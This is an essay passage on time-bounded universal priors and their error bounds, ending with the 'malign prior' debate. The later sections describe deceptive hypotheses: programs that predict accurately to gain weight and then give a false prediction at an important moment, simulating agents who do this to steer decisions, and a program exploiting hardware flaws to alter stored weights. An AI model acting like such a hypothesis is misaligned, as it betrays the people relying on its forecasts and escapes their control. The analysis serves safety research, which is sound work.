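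Filan and colleagues extend the result for S_Kt to probabilistic sources that are "estimable in polynomial time". A source meets this condition if some algorithm calculates the probability of every string to within a constant factor, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let L be the expected total loss, over n predictions, of a predictor that knows the source. The excess loss of S_Kt is then at most

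2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows no faster than log n, with a constant that depends on the source. Since L cannot exceed n, the excess is at most of order √(n log n). If the source is deterministic and correct predictions incur no loss, L is zero and S_Kt makes only about log n errors.

Schmidhuber's prior also makes about log n errors on any sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. The proof fails for probabilistic sources because the random bits a program reads count towards its length, so the second charge for length applies to them too. The argument that S_Kt gives x a weight of about μ(x), its true probability, shows a weight of only about μ(x)² for Schmidhuber's prior. If the prior's predictions followed μ(x)², it would give odds of 81 to 1 on heads, instead of 9 to 1, for a coin with a 90% chance of heads. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior lacks the same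 guarantee for probabilistic sources, but they leave the question open.

They also work out how long it takes to calculate each prior to within a fixed relative error.

| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence printed in polynomial time | Order log n | Order log n |
| Excess loss on a probabilistic source estimable in polynomial time | Open | At most order √(n log n) |
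| Time sufficient for any string of n bits | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| Polynomial time for every string | Impossible | Impossible |
| Time sufficient along a sequence printed in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

S_Kt learns more, but it is much harder to calculate. After k phases of FAST, everything still untried can add at most 2^−k to Schmidhuber's sum, but programs longer than k bits could still add as much as 1/(k+1) to S_Kt if they print x quickly. To get most of the sum for an arbitrary string of n bits, Schmidhuber's prior needs about 2n phases, while S_Kt needs more than 2^n to guarantee the same. Each phase takes about twice as long as the last, so the running time needed for the S_Kt guarantee is doubly exponential in n.

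The impossibility result adapts Putnam's argument against computable predictors. If some algorithm approximated S_Kt in polynomial time, Putnam's method could build a sequence on which a predictor based on the approximation errs at every step. But a polynomial-time program could print that sequence, so the predictor should make only about log n errors on it, which is a contradiction.

A predictor that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989 trades generality for speed. As Filan and colleagues describe it, the user fixes a polynomial time limit in advance and considers only sources whose programs use a number of bits proportional to log n. If that number is 3 × log₂ n, there are only n³ programs to consider, and the predictor runs in polynomial time. But it can fail on a source that needs a larger polynomial time limit. S_Kt has no such limit, but no polynomial-time algorithm can calculate it. *A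 Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) makes the speed prior finite by fixing the length of the programs, and acknowledges that the result is then not guaranteed to converge to the full prior.

### A world that takes 10^120 steps

Suppose that "World" is a 1,000-bit program that computes an entire world to print our observations, and that it takes 10^120 steps. Since log₂ 10^120 is about 398.6, a factor of 1/t adds about 399 bits to World's penalty. Any limit T below 10^120 excludes World. "Shortcut" is a 1,300-bit program that predicts the same data equally well in 10^15 steps. The table gives each program's total penalty in bits under each prior.

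| Prior | World | Shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 1,000 | 1,300 | World leads by 300 bits |
| S_Kt | 1,399 | 1,350 | Shortcut leads by 49 bits |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2,399 | 2,650 | World leads by 251 bits |
| Universal prior with T = 10^30 | Excluded | 1,300 | Only Shortcut remains |

Shortcut is faster than World by a factor of 10^105, or about 2^349, so S_Kt gives it more weight than World if it is less than 349 bits longer. Schmidhuber's prior counts every extra bit twice, so there Shortcut must be less than about 174 bits longer. A speed prior can therefore favour the slow world over an efficient predictor if the predictor's program is long enough.

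Now suppose that Shortcut is slightly less accurate than World and loses one extra bit in every thousand observations. With T at 10^30, World never catches up. Under S_Kt, World makes up its 49-bit deficit after about 49,000 observations, if we ignore the growth in running times. Even a hypothesis as short as World with almost no running time would start only 399 bits ahead, and at the same rate of loss World would catch up after 399,000 observations.

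In the discussion of *Efficient Induction*, an online essay about priors over hypotheses that take little computation, one commenter calls the speed prior "flat-out falsified" by the enormous amount of computation physics requires. That is too strong for a world of 10^120 steps, because the penalty is 399 bits, which is small compared with the evidence in a long record. The essay's author also thinks the speed prior is much worse than his own proposals, but one of those is a penalty based on the logarithm of running time, which, counted in bits, is the factor 1/t in S_Kt.

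The objection is stronger if the time needed to compute physics grows exponentially with the size of the world. The essay concedes that ordinary circuits almost certainly cannot compute our universe efficiently, because its probabilities are quantum. If the fastest classical program needs about 2^n steps for a world of n particles, the penalty is about n bits, and no feasible record could offset it for a large world. *Efficient Induction* therefore suggests replacing ordinary circuits with quantum ones. Schmidhuber draws the opposite conclusion, predicting that apparent randomness in nature comes from a short, fast program.

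### Other ways to make the class checkable

Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, do not fix T in advance. With each observation, their predictor derives one theorem of a chosen axiom system and checks whether it proves that some function is total, meaning that an algorithm for the function gives an answer for every input. At observation n, the time limit is the largest value at n of any function proved total so far. The predictor runs all programs of at most n bits up to that limit. It discards a program that prints a wrong bit, but only suspends one that runs out of time. A suspended program can return once the limit has risen, though each return halves its weight.

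They prove that this predictor learns a deterministic sequence if the axiom system can prove some function total, meaning defined for every input, and that function eventually exceeds the running time of at least one program for the sequence. Stronger axioms therefore make more sequences learnable. A weak system called RCA₀ proves totality only for the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before the loop starts. The Ackermann function grows faster than any of these, so a predictor based on RCA₀ is not guaranteed to learn a sequence if every program for it takes that long to run. A predictor based on Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, does learn it, but some computable running times outgrow every function that Peano arithmetic can prove total.

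If some program prints the sequence using at most a constant number of steps per bit on average, n² is an adequate limit and RCA₀ is enough. Zimmermann and Cremers note that inserting a clock signal for each passing step would bring every sequence into this category and make universal induction computable. But something has to supply the signals, and an observer inside a computed world normally cannot count the steps the world's program takes between observations.

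A limit on memory also makes it possible to check whether a program will ever print again. A machine with s bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, has at most 2^s states. If it runs for more than 2^s steps without reading or printing anything, it must have repeated a state, so it is looping and will never print again. This check may take a long time. A memory limit also excludes different worlds than a time limit does, since it rules out those that are too large to store rather than those that take too long to run.

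*Efficient Induction* shows how easily such a scheme can penalise size too heavily. In its first version, a hypothesis consists of a universe's initial state, written out in full, and a logical circuit that computes the next state and the next observation. The weight falls exponentially with the length of this description, so a universe with a state of 10^80 bits is penalised by at least 10^80 bits. Letting a short program generate the state and the circuit solves this problem, since doubling the size of a uniform universe then adds only about one bit to the program. The essay also considers keeping every hypothesis that is efficient enough and discarding the rest, but rejects this because larger universes take more work to compute, so the rule would in effect cap the universe's size.

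In *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023) replace programs with circuits. Each circuit takes the position of a bit in a fixed-length string and computes that bit. It consists of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1 and can be combined to compute any logical function. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its number of gates, so there is no halting problem. In the prior they had in mind, a circuit has g gates with probability 2^−(g+1), and all circuits of the same size are equally likely.

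They also study a simpler predictor that always uses the smallest circuit consistent with the bits so far. Whenever it is wrong, the smallest consistent circuit grows by at least one gate. The number of errors therefore cannot exceed the number of gates in the smallest circuit for the whole string. If the string comes from the prior just described, the chance of more than ten errors is at most 1 in 2,048. (This doesn't count ties, when circuits of the same size disagree about the next bit.)

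Circuit size can penalise running time far more heavily than S_Kt does. Wyeth and Sturtivant point out that a short program with a long running time may turn into a very large circuit. If no circuit can avoid most of World's 10^120 steps, World's penalty is at least one bit per gate, or roughly 10^120 bits instead of 399, which in practice is close to a hard limit on running time.

One argument for circuits is that they don't depend on the choice of universal machine, but their weights still depend on the choice of gates. Building an AND gate takes two NAND gates, so a circuit may double in size when we switch from AND gates to NAND gates. Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the length of every program, while changing the gates can multiply the size of a circuit. If each gate halves the weight, a circuit that grows from 100 gates to 200 has its weight reduced by a factor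 of at least 2^100.

### Efficient prediction and one-way functions

Checking every string takes an enormous number of steps, even when each one is easy to check. Cut-off induction with N = 100 and T = 10^9 may take about 10^39 steps, and each additional bit of length doubles the total. Results from cryptography give strong reasons to doubt that any fast algorithm can, in general, find the important programs without trying them all.

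A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators. These are fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses.

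Suppose a generator stretches a seed of 1,000 bits into a string of a million bits. The generator and its seed form a short, fast program for the string, so S_Kt loses at most about 1,000 bits on it, plus the length of the generator's code and the logarithm of its running time. A polynomial-time predictor can barely do better than guessing, so it loses close to a million bits. These numbers only illustrate the scale, since the theorems apply to sufficiently long seeds. The exact posterior would identify the right program early in the string, but no fast algorithm could compute that posterior.

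*The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (2026) shows that short, fast programs can be hard to find. If one-way functions exist, there are sources of N-bit strings where every string has a fast program of about √N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a million-bit string, such an algorithm would almost always fail to find a fast program of 500,000 bits, even though one of about 1,000 bits exists. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves a related gap for infinite sequences. Under the same assumption, for any rate s below one half, some sequences have fast programs that need at most s bits per symbol, but polynomial-time betting strategies cannot exploit these sequences at any rate below one half.

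The connection also holds in the other direction. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin studied "universal extrapolation". *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) explains that this is possible if, for every polynomial-time random program, we can take the beginning of an output and draw a continuation with the right probabilities. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a version of their theorem that requires success only at infinitely many input lengths. It states that universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. For one half of the equivalence, a good extrapolator could predict the output of a pseudorandom generator and so distinguish it from coin tosses. For the other half, if every easy-to-compute function has a fast inverter, we can work back from the observed data to random bits that could have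 produced them, then run the program forward from there.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys recent work on a harder task, in which one algorithm must predict every source whose program has s bits and runs in time t. The algorithm is allowed time polynomial in s, t and the required accuracy. The survey reports a theorem by Hirahara and Nanashima that such an algorithm exists if an efficient method can tell strings with short, fast programs from strings with no short program at all. The algorithm predicts from the output of a universal machine that receives t random bits and runs for a time set by t. This is very close to cut-off induction with N and T both equal to t.

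An older sampling method could predict from this distribution, but its running time was exponential in the data's "computational depth", which is roughly the number of bits by which the best description gets shorter when the time limit is removed. For a source with an s-bit program, the depth can be of order s. The newer method divides the record into blocks and, when predicting within a block, gives the universal machine all the earlier blocks as free information. The depths of the blocks add up to about s, plus a term of order log t for each block. With enough blocks, a typical one has depth of order log t, so the running time for that block, which is exponential in its depth, is polynomial in t.

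The theorem requires a very long record, with a number of observations that grows with ε^−6 × δ^−5, where ε is the permitted error in the predicted probabilities and δ is the permitted rate of failure. If both are 0.1, that factor is 10^11. Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem whether a factor of ε^−2 × δ^−1, or 1,000 in this case, would be enough.

They also show that any algorithm for this task would rule out one-way functions, so anyone who believes secure cryptography is possible should expect that no such algorithm exists. Ordinary data can still be predictable, because the hard cases come from sources like pseudorandom generators. Goldberg and colleagues note that successful machine learning systems have no guarantee covering every efficient source. But a fast predictor cannot in general reproduce the posterior of a time-bounded universal prior. A hypothesis may have nearly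 all the posterior weight and still not affect the predictor's output, because the predictor never finds it.

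## The view that bounded induction keeps strange hypotheses harmless

In *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq (2025) proves that a predictor with limits on program length, running time and memory predicts almost as well as the best program within those limits. The proof assumes nothing about the other programs, which may describe simulated worlds or worlds about to end. Bushnaq concludes that the predictor behaves sensibly even if none of its programs describes how the data arise.

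### Cut-off induction

Cut-off induction is Bayesian prediction from a uniform prior over all programs of N bits that run within T steps. Bushnaq defines it for data that come in pairs of an input and a label, such as a weather map and a single bit for whether it rained the next day. For each new input, the machine copies it onto its work tape, returns to its starting state and runs every N-bit program from the beginning. It reads each program's output as the binary digits of a probability that the label is 1, so 11 means 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%. The inductor averages these probabilities using the programs' current weights. When the label arrives, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that label.

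The machine stops any program that takes more than T steps or reaches the end of a fixed-length work tape. The step count restarts with every input, so T applies to each prediction separately. A program can use earlier observations if the input includes them and they fit on the tape. Trying every program is far too slow in practice, but Bushnaq uses the method as a toy model for thinking about advanced AI.

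### The error bound and its proof

Let g be an efficient predictor whose program has L bits, where L is at most N. By the padding argument, the strings that begin with this program have a combined prior weight of at least 2^−L.

Let y be the sequence of labels, and let p(y) be the product of the probabilities that a program p gave to them, one after another. The inductor's probability for the first label is the sum of 2^−N × p(y₁) over all programs. Its probability for the second label is the sum of 2^−N × p(y₁) × p(y₂), divided by the previous sum, because updating divides the weights by their new total. When we multiply the two predictions, the first sum cancels. The same thing happens at every later step, so the product of all the inductor's predictions is

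m(y) = Σ 2^−N × p(y), over all programs p of N bits.

The strings that begin with g's program contribute at least 2^−L × g(y) to this sum. As in the general error bound, it follows that

log₂(1/m(y)) ≤ log₂(1/g(y)) + L.

The inductor's total log loss is at most that of the efficient predictor plus the predictor's length in bits. Bushnaq emphasises that the inputs need not come from any fixed distribution. The bound still holds if an inductor that has learned from pictures of animals outdoors starts to receive pictures taken indoors, although g must also do well on the indoor pictures for the bound to be useful. (He derives a similar bound for neural networks.)

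### Why a good approximation is enough

If the labels come from a random process, the bound on the inductor's expected total loss has three parts. The first is L. The second is the entropy of the process, which is the loss that even someone who knew the true probabilities would expect. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra expected loss g incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones.

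Suppose each label is 1 with a probability of 90%. Someone who knew this would lose an average of 0.469 bits per label. A 1,000-bit program that always predicts 1 with a probability of 80% loses 0.522 bits, or 0.053 more. Over 10,000 labels, the ceiling on the inductor's expected loss is therefore 1,000 bits for the program's length, 4,690 for unavoidable noise and 529 for the program's inaccuracy. But the bound holds for every efficient predictor, so the lowest ceiling applies. A 1,400-bit program that predicts 1 with a probability of 88% loses only 0.003 bits per label more than the unavoidable amount, and it gives the lower ceiling after about 8,000 labels. As the record grows, the lowest ceiling comes from longer and more accurate programs, until they reach the length limit.

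Bushnaq defended this approach in the comments on Cole Wyeth's essay *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The essay concerns Paul Christiano's argument that agents inside simple simulated worlds could control some of the universal prior's predictions. One critic pointed out that a time limit will usually exclude our universe, so the surviving programs will not resemble scientific hypotheses. Bushnaq replied that he only wants a computable predictor that works well, and that most science outside particle physics already consists of finding approximations that need less computation.

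The critic answered that scientists judge a theory such as evolution by its own complexity, without counting the approximations they use to work out its consequences. For predictive accuracy, Bushnaq has the stronger argument, since the bound does not depend on whether g is true. The critic's point matters more for predictions in unfamiliar conditions, where a true theory still holds but a program that merely fits the record may fail.

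Bushnaq admits that some problems probably have no efficient predictor. He relies on the observation that people predict many things well with a practical amount of computation, and says he does not know why this is possible.

Where an efficient predictor does exist, a strange hypothesis has limited influence over the forecasts. Its weight makes no difference when it predicts the same as g, and it loses weight relative to g when they differ and g is right. Suppose it starts with a million times g's weight and gives each label a probability of one half, while g predicts every label correctly and with certainty. After 20 labels the two have about the same weight, and after 30 g is ahead by about 1,000 to 1.

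### Changing the machine

The choice of universal machine affects the bound on total loss only moderately. Bushnaq notes that a program that uses s cells of memory and t steps on one machine can run on another in a constant multiple of s cells and a constant multiple of t × log₂ t steps. If the new machine has that much memory and time, the bound otherwise changes only by the length of a translator that lets the new machine imitate the old one.

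If a 1,000-bit predictor needs 10^9 steps and the translator takes 300 bits, the new machine needs about 3 × 10^10 steps, times a constant, and a length limit of at least 1,300 bits. The upper bound on excess loss rises from 1,000 bits to 1,300. If the new machine keeps the old limits, the predictor may be excluded from the class, as Law was when every program became three bits longer.

Bushnaq calls cut-off induction "somewhat" invariant for this reason, and expects the translator to be short for most machines people would consider using. But even a short translator can change which hypothesis gets the most weight. If g is 50 bits shorter than a rival on the old machine, and only g needs the 300-bit translator on the new one, g could be 250 bits longer than the rival there. The ceiling rises by less than a third, but the odds, which were 2^50 to 1 in favour of g, become 2^250 to 1 against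 it.

### The timing objection

In the same discussion, the critic argued that a good predictor should also generalise well and have no goals of its own. Bushnaq answered that the error bounds ensure this. The critic disagreed, because a program with goals could predict very well on average, behave well for as long as necessary, and still make a false prediction when doing so would help it most.

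The objection doesn't depend on goals. Small world, the hypothesis in which a machine runs out of memory at bit 64, also predicts reasonably well until a particular moment and then fails. The objection arises because the bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs.

Suppose a rival outweighs g by 1,000 to 1, and both have predicted every label correctly for years, so their odds have not changed. The rival is now certain that the next label will be 0, and g is certain that it will be 1. The inductor assigns a probability of 1/1,001 to a 1. If the label is 1, the inductor loses log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, and the rival's weight falls to zero. Averaged over a million observations, this loss is about 0.00001 bits per observation, so a test of average accuracy would hardly detect it. But the inductor was 99.9% confident in the wrong answer, which matters if the label is whether a dam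 will hold.

If g has 1,000 bits and never errs, the bound permits at most 1,000 bits of such losses. The number of failures this allows depends on how confident the inductor is each time.

| Probability given to the wrong label | Loss each time, in bits | Most failures within 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.152 | 6,578 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 301 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 19.9 | 50 |

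The first row could matter a great deal to an agent. An inductor can assign, thousands of times, a 10% chance to a disaster that never comes, and a 10% chance may be enough to make an agent abandon a good plan.

### Why repeated failures are harder

Each extra failure requires a rival with more prior weight. Suppose the inductor fails in May and again in June, each time with 99.9% confidence. The June rival must be about 1,000 times as heavy as g. But the June rival predicts May correctly, so the May rival must outweigh both the June rival and g by 1,000 to 1, making it about a million times as heavy as g. If the inductor also fails in April, the April rival must be about a billion times as heavy as g.

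If we count only the shortest program for each rival, the June rival is about 990 bits long, the May rival 980 and the April rival 970. In a series of 100 failures, the rival that caused the first would have to be about three bits long. A program that short is very unlikely to match a 1,000-bit predictor over a long record. If no program shorter than 900 bits can do so, only about ten late failures of this kind can occur. Early failures can happen more easily, because a crude program can match a short record, but they are part of ordinary learning.

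The posterior at any moment can also serve as the prior for what follows, so the inductor's future excess loss relative to g is at most log₂(1/q), where q is g's current share. When the 1,000-to-1 rival is about to fail, q is 1/1,001 and the bound is about 10 bits, which allows one such failure but not two.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, prove the bound on future errors that Hutter illustrates with the camera. After a record x of n observations, the universal prior's future excess loss is at most

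K(μ | x) + K(n) + a constant,

where μ is the true process and K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ when given x. Their proof constructs a predictor that switches, at observation n, to weights based on what the record has revealed. The term K(n) is there because the predictor has to contain the time of the switch.

For a record of a million observations, K(n) is at most about 40 bits, plus a constant. Even if the record already contained everything about μ, and we ignored the constants, the bound would still allow four failures of 10 bits each. Chernov and colleagues also note that the universal prior is too general to allow useful statements about its accuracy at any particular time. For simpler classes, such as independent draws from one fixed distribution, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

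Their result doesn't automatically extend to cut-off induction. The predictor in the proof uses the universal prior as one of its parts. A cut-off inductor may take about 2^N times as long as any program in its class, so it cannot generally use itself as a part in the same way.

Counting errors instead of bits does not remove the difficulty. Hutter shows in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that a universal predictor makes finitely many errors on data from a computable distribution if someone who knew the distribution would also make finitely many, but one of the universal predictor's errors could still be disastrous.

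### Replies on both sides

Bushnaq's position has some support, because an isolated error is usually easy to repair. If a rival is wrong only about label k, it can be corrected with a routine like the one in Hutter's proof, which reverses a program's output at one chosen place. The correction takes K(k) + c extra bits, where c is a constant. If the repaired program fits within the limits, the rival can outweigh it by at most that many bits, which rules out very large leads at positions that are easy to describe. However, an ordinary position near the millionth label may take 20 bits or more to specify, so the rival could still lead by a million to one. The argument also doesn't cover a rival that keeps making errors after k.

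Wyeth argues that the moments when a strange world would depart from ordinary physics must be easy to describe. Fewer than 2^b moments have descriptions shorter than b bits, so such moments eventually become rare and the predictor should learn not to expect a departure. But he concedes that K, the length of a moment's shortest description, grows very slowly, so the possibility of a departure could influence predictions for many years, especially around important events.

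Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, replies that the simulators could abandon each copy of our world after altering it and start again from an unaltered copy. The combined weight of the simulations would then not decline as the record grew. But if rivals with 99.9% of the weight predicted a departure at every step, the error bound for a 1,000-bit predictor would allow this for only about 100 steps. After that, most of the weight must belong to hypotheses that do not predict an immediate departure, though they may still predict one later.

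Bushnaq also thinks the leading program is unlikely to be an inductor itself, because an inductor that runs some program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. His critic replies that a complex world may take more bits to describe than many inductors do.

Each is right in a different case. Suppose an inner inductor is 200 bits long. If it makes the same predictions as the outer inductor, its share stays at 2^−200. It can take the lead only by predicting much better, which requires a prior that suits the data better. If it loses only 300 bits while learning what g already contains, its length and loss add up to 500 bits, against 1,000 for g. It would then outweigh g by 2^500 to 1, and a single confident error by the inner inductor could add about 500 bits to the outer inductor's loss, which is within the bound. Having to make each prediction within T steps makes such a large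 advantage harder for the inner inductor to achieve, but not impossible.

Some harmful predictions never incur a loss. The critic mentions false predictions about plans that nobody is likely to choose. If people reject a safe plan because a program predicts that it will end in disaster, no observation ever contradicts the prediction. The critic also mentions performative predictions, which help bring about what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank, and the program that made the forecast then gains weight for being right. In both cases the error bound holds, but the loss does not measure the harm.

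Bushnaq cautions that the proof assumes programs can only output predictions, whereas a program on real hardware might exploit a flaw in the machine. If it altered its own weight or the stored weight of g, the inductor would no longer follow Bayes' rule and the cancellation in the proof would fail. Strictly isolating the programs would address this problem, but it would not prevent a program from printing a false prediction at a critical moment.

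### What a bound on one prediction would need

Bounding a single prediction requires a minimum for g's posterior share when the prediction is made. If g's share is q, the inductor assigns every outcome at least q times the probability that g assigns it. If q is 99%, the inductor's probability for any event is within one percentage point of g's. If q is 1/1,001, the inductor may assign a probability of only 0.1% to an event to which g assigns probability 1.

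A smaller share can be enough if the inductor may withhold its answer. For simplicity, suppose every program gives a definite answer and g is always right. The inductor answers only when the programs on one side have a combined share below a threshold ε. Otherwise it waits for the correct label or asks a person for it. As long as g's share is at least ε, the correct side never falls below the threshold, so every answer the inductor gives is correct.

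The inductor can withhold only a limited number of answers, because each time it does, the correct label eliminates at least a fraction ε of the total weight. This raises g's share of the weight, which cannot exceed 1. If that share starts at ε = 1/1,001, the inductor withholds at most about 6,900 answers. If it starts at one in a billion, the limit is about 21 billion. The method also needs the correct label to be available before anyone has to act, which is often impossible for the most important decisions.

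We cannot establish from the past record alone that g has the required share, since a rival that will fail tomorrow may have predicted everything correctly so far. We therefore have to assume a limit on how many bits ahead of g such a rival can be. Withholding answers may be practical if the limit is 10 bits. But allowing for the inner inductor, with its 500-bit lead, requires a threshold so low that the guarantee permits more than 10^150 withheld answers.

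## The view that worlds which simulate ours keep substantial weight

An error bound offers little reassurance if the prior favors some rival hypothesis over every reliable predictor by hundreds of bits. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the unbounded universal prior contains such rivals: simple worlds whose inhabitants simulate ours to influence anyone who relies on the predictions. Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), where "malign" means that the predictions serve somebody else's goals. Much of the debate has taken place on the online forum LessWrong, whose index page for the topic, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists ten posts from June 2018 to April 2025.

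### From simple laws to a deliberate error

Xu considers a predictor that guesses what a person will type next. One possible program simulates the person and the room, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and reads off the typing. The third takes by far the most computation, but it may be the shortest, because the universe was probably easier to describe at its start than the Earth is now. Most of its code would serve to locate the person's keystrokes in the universe's history. A fourth program simulates a different universe, in which somebody simulates ours, and reads the keystrokes from that simulation. If the other universe is simple and the simulation is easy to find in it, this program may be shorter still.

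A program of very few bits could generate such a universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. Evolution is a fairly simple regularity, so a hospitable world that runs long enough will probably produce agents, meaning beings that act on preferences. More resources help with almost any goal, so these agents are likely to spread and control more and more of their world. Their emergence and spread don't make the program longer, because it contains only the laws and the starting state.

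The program also needs a rule for reading bits out of its world, such as printing the state of one particular cell every thousand ticks. The inhabitants cannot observe this rule, but once they understand their physics, they can work out which rules would be shortest and take control of the places where those rules apply. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. We could choose its output by moving iron. That program is long and has hardly any weight, so agents in the Game of Life would do better to control the cells that were alive at the start, which are easy to specify. They could also write the same message in many such places at once.

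The agents want to influence decisions that somebody in another world may make using a universal prior. In Xu's example, the decision is which program to write and run next, and the agents want the answer to be a program that brings them into existence there. To gain weight, they first simulate the other world and copy its observations, bit by bit, to the places they control. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, quotes Christiano's phrase for this stage, "getting our foot in the door". As long as the copies are accurate, the data cannot reduce the agents' weight relative to ordinary physics, so the agents copy accurately until an important moment and then write something false to influence the decision.

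Xu describes this as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all worlds. Even if most simple worlds have no agents, or agents with no interest in us, one exception would be enough. But that world determines the predictions only if its program is short compared with every other program that predicts the data equally well.

### What each hypothesis costs in bits

Cole Wyeth gave the two worlds names. Predictoria is the world where somebody uses the universal prior, and Adversaria is the world that tries to influence the result. Wei Dai compared the corresponding programs in a comment on Wyeth's *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), a defence of an idealised agent that plans with a universal prior. He assumed for simplicity that both worlds are deterministic and have the same laws of physics, P. The length of the direct program is

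K(P) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions, given P) + K(pointer to the observer),

and the length of the simulating program is

K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions, given P) + K(pointer to the simulation).

The laws take the same number of bits in both, and the starting conditions may take about the same number. Adversaria's computers and hidden equipment for intervening add no bits, because they develop when the program runs the laws forward. Dai concludes that each simulation has roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, together they outweigh the real Predictoria by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits.

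This requires that civilisations like Predictoria's fairly often grow into civilisations like Adversaria's. Dai accepts that some will not, but expects the number of simulations to make up for it. If one in a thousand grew this way, the lead would fall by ten bits, to 30.

Running a trillion simulations may help Adversaria less than it seems. A trillion pointers of equal length need at least 40 bits each to be distinct, so Adversaria would do just as well with a single simulation in a place whose pointer was 40 bits shorter. A reply to Wyeth's later essay, *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, likewise denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. The weight depends on what share of the easily specified places in Adversaria contain the observer's data.

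The formula also leaves part of the pointer's length implicit. If Adversaria simulates many worlds with different starting conditions, the pointer has to pick out a simulation of Predictoria from among them, which takes much of the information needed to describe Predictoria itself. The simulators can reduce this added length only if they have some reason to concentrate on worlds like Predictoria.

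### The anthropic update

The simulators gain nothing by predicting the temperature inside a distant star, since nobody's decision depends on it. They can restrict themselves to places where somebody bases an important decision on a universal prior, and where that prior is defined using a machine on which Adversaria's program is short. Xu reports that people sometimes call the resulting advantage the "anthropic update", because the simulators reason from the conditions under which anyone would consult them.

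A short derivation shows how large the advantage is. Call any sequence of bits that a program could read out of a world a stream. The direct programs spread their weight over all streams. Let Z be the total weight they give to the target streams, meaning those that the simulators want to influence. Let 2^−A be the total weight of the simulators' programs, where A allows for the bits that describe their world, the bits for the reading rule and the chance that the inhabitants make the attempt. Suppose they divide this weight among the target streams in the same proportions as the direct programs do. A target stream with direct weight d then gets 2^−A × d/Z from the simulators, and the odds in favour of simulation are

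(2^−A × d/Z) / d = 2^−A / Z.

The simulators therefore lead whenever A is less than log₂(1/Z). Suppose 2^10 of 2^40 equally weighted streams are targets, so Z is 2^−30.

| Programs | Weight on all targets together | Weight on each target | Odds against the direct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2^−30 | 2^−40 | Even |
| Simulators, A = 20 bits | 2^−20 | 2^−30 | 1,024 to 1 in favour |
| Simulators, A = 50 bits | 2^−50 | 2^−60 | About a million to 1 against |
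| Explicit definition of the targets, 15 bits | 2^−15 | 2^−25 | 32,768 to 1 in favour |

The last row represents a program that contains no simulators. The program has a written definition of an important decision and reads only streams that satisfy it. Like the simulators, it benefits from ignoring all other streams, but it contains nobody who might want to falsify a prediction. Wyeth makes a related point when he requires intelligent life in Adversaria to evolve. A program that had to define intelligence could use the same definition to point at the predictor in Predictoria and leave Adversaria out.

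Whether the simulators outweigh the explicit definition depends only on which takes fewer bits, not on Z. The case for the simulators is that a definition of "important decision made with a universal prior" would be long, whereas simple laws can produce beings who work it out for themselves. The malign prior argument depends on the definition's length more than on any other number, and I know of no estimate of it that would settle the question.

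Xu roughly estimates two parts of the update. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a machine on which the simulators' world is simple, which contributes 20 to 30 bits. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest the simulators, which contributes another 10 bits. Most of log₂(1/Z) would have to come from how rarely a stream chosen by a simple rule consists of a predictor's observations.

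Xu also suggests a way to remove the part of the simulators' advantage that depends on the choice of universal machine. The users of the prior could let precise details of their own history determine which machine they use. Simulators who lacked the computing power to reproduce that history would not know which predictors favoured them. This fails if some simulators can reproduce the history with little computation, or if simulators who favour different machines cooperate.

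### Xu's estimates

Xu offers the following figures as guesses.

| Item | Bytes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 | 32 |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 | 64 |
| Rule for reading bits | 2 | 16 |
| Total, rounded up | 16 | 128 |
| Reasonable range for the total | 10 to 1,000 | 80 to 8,000 |
| Information in the observations before an important decision | About 1,000,000 | About 8,000,000 |

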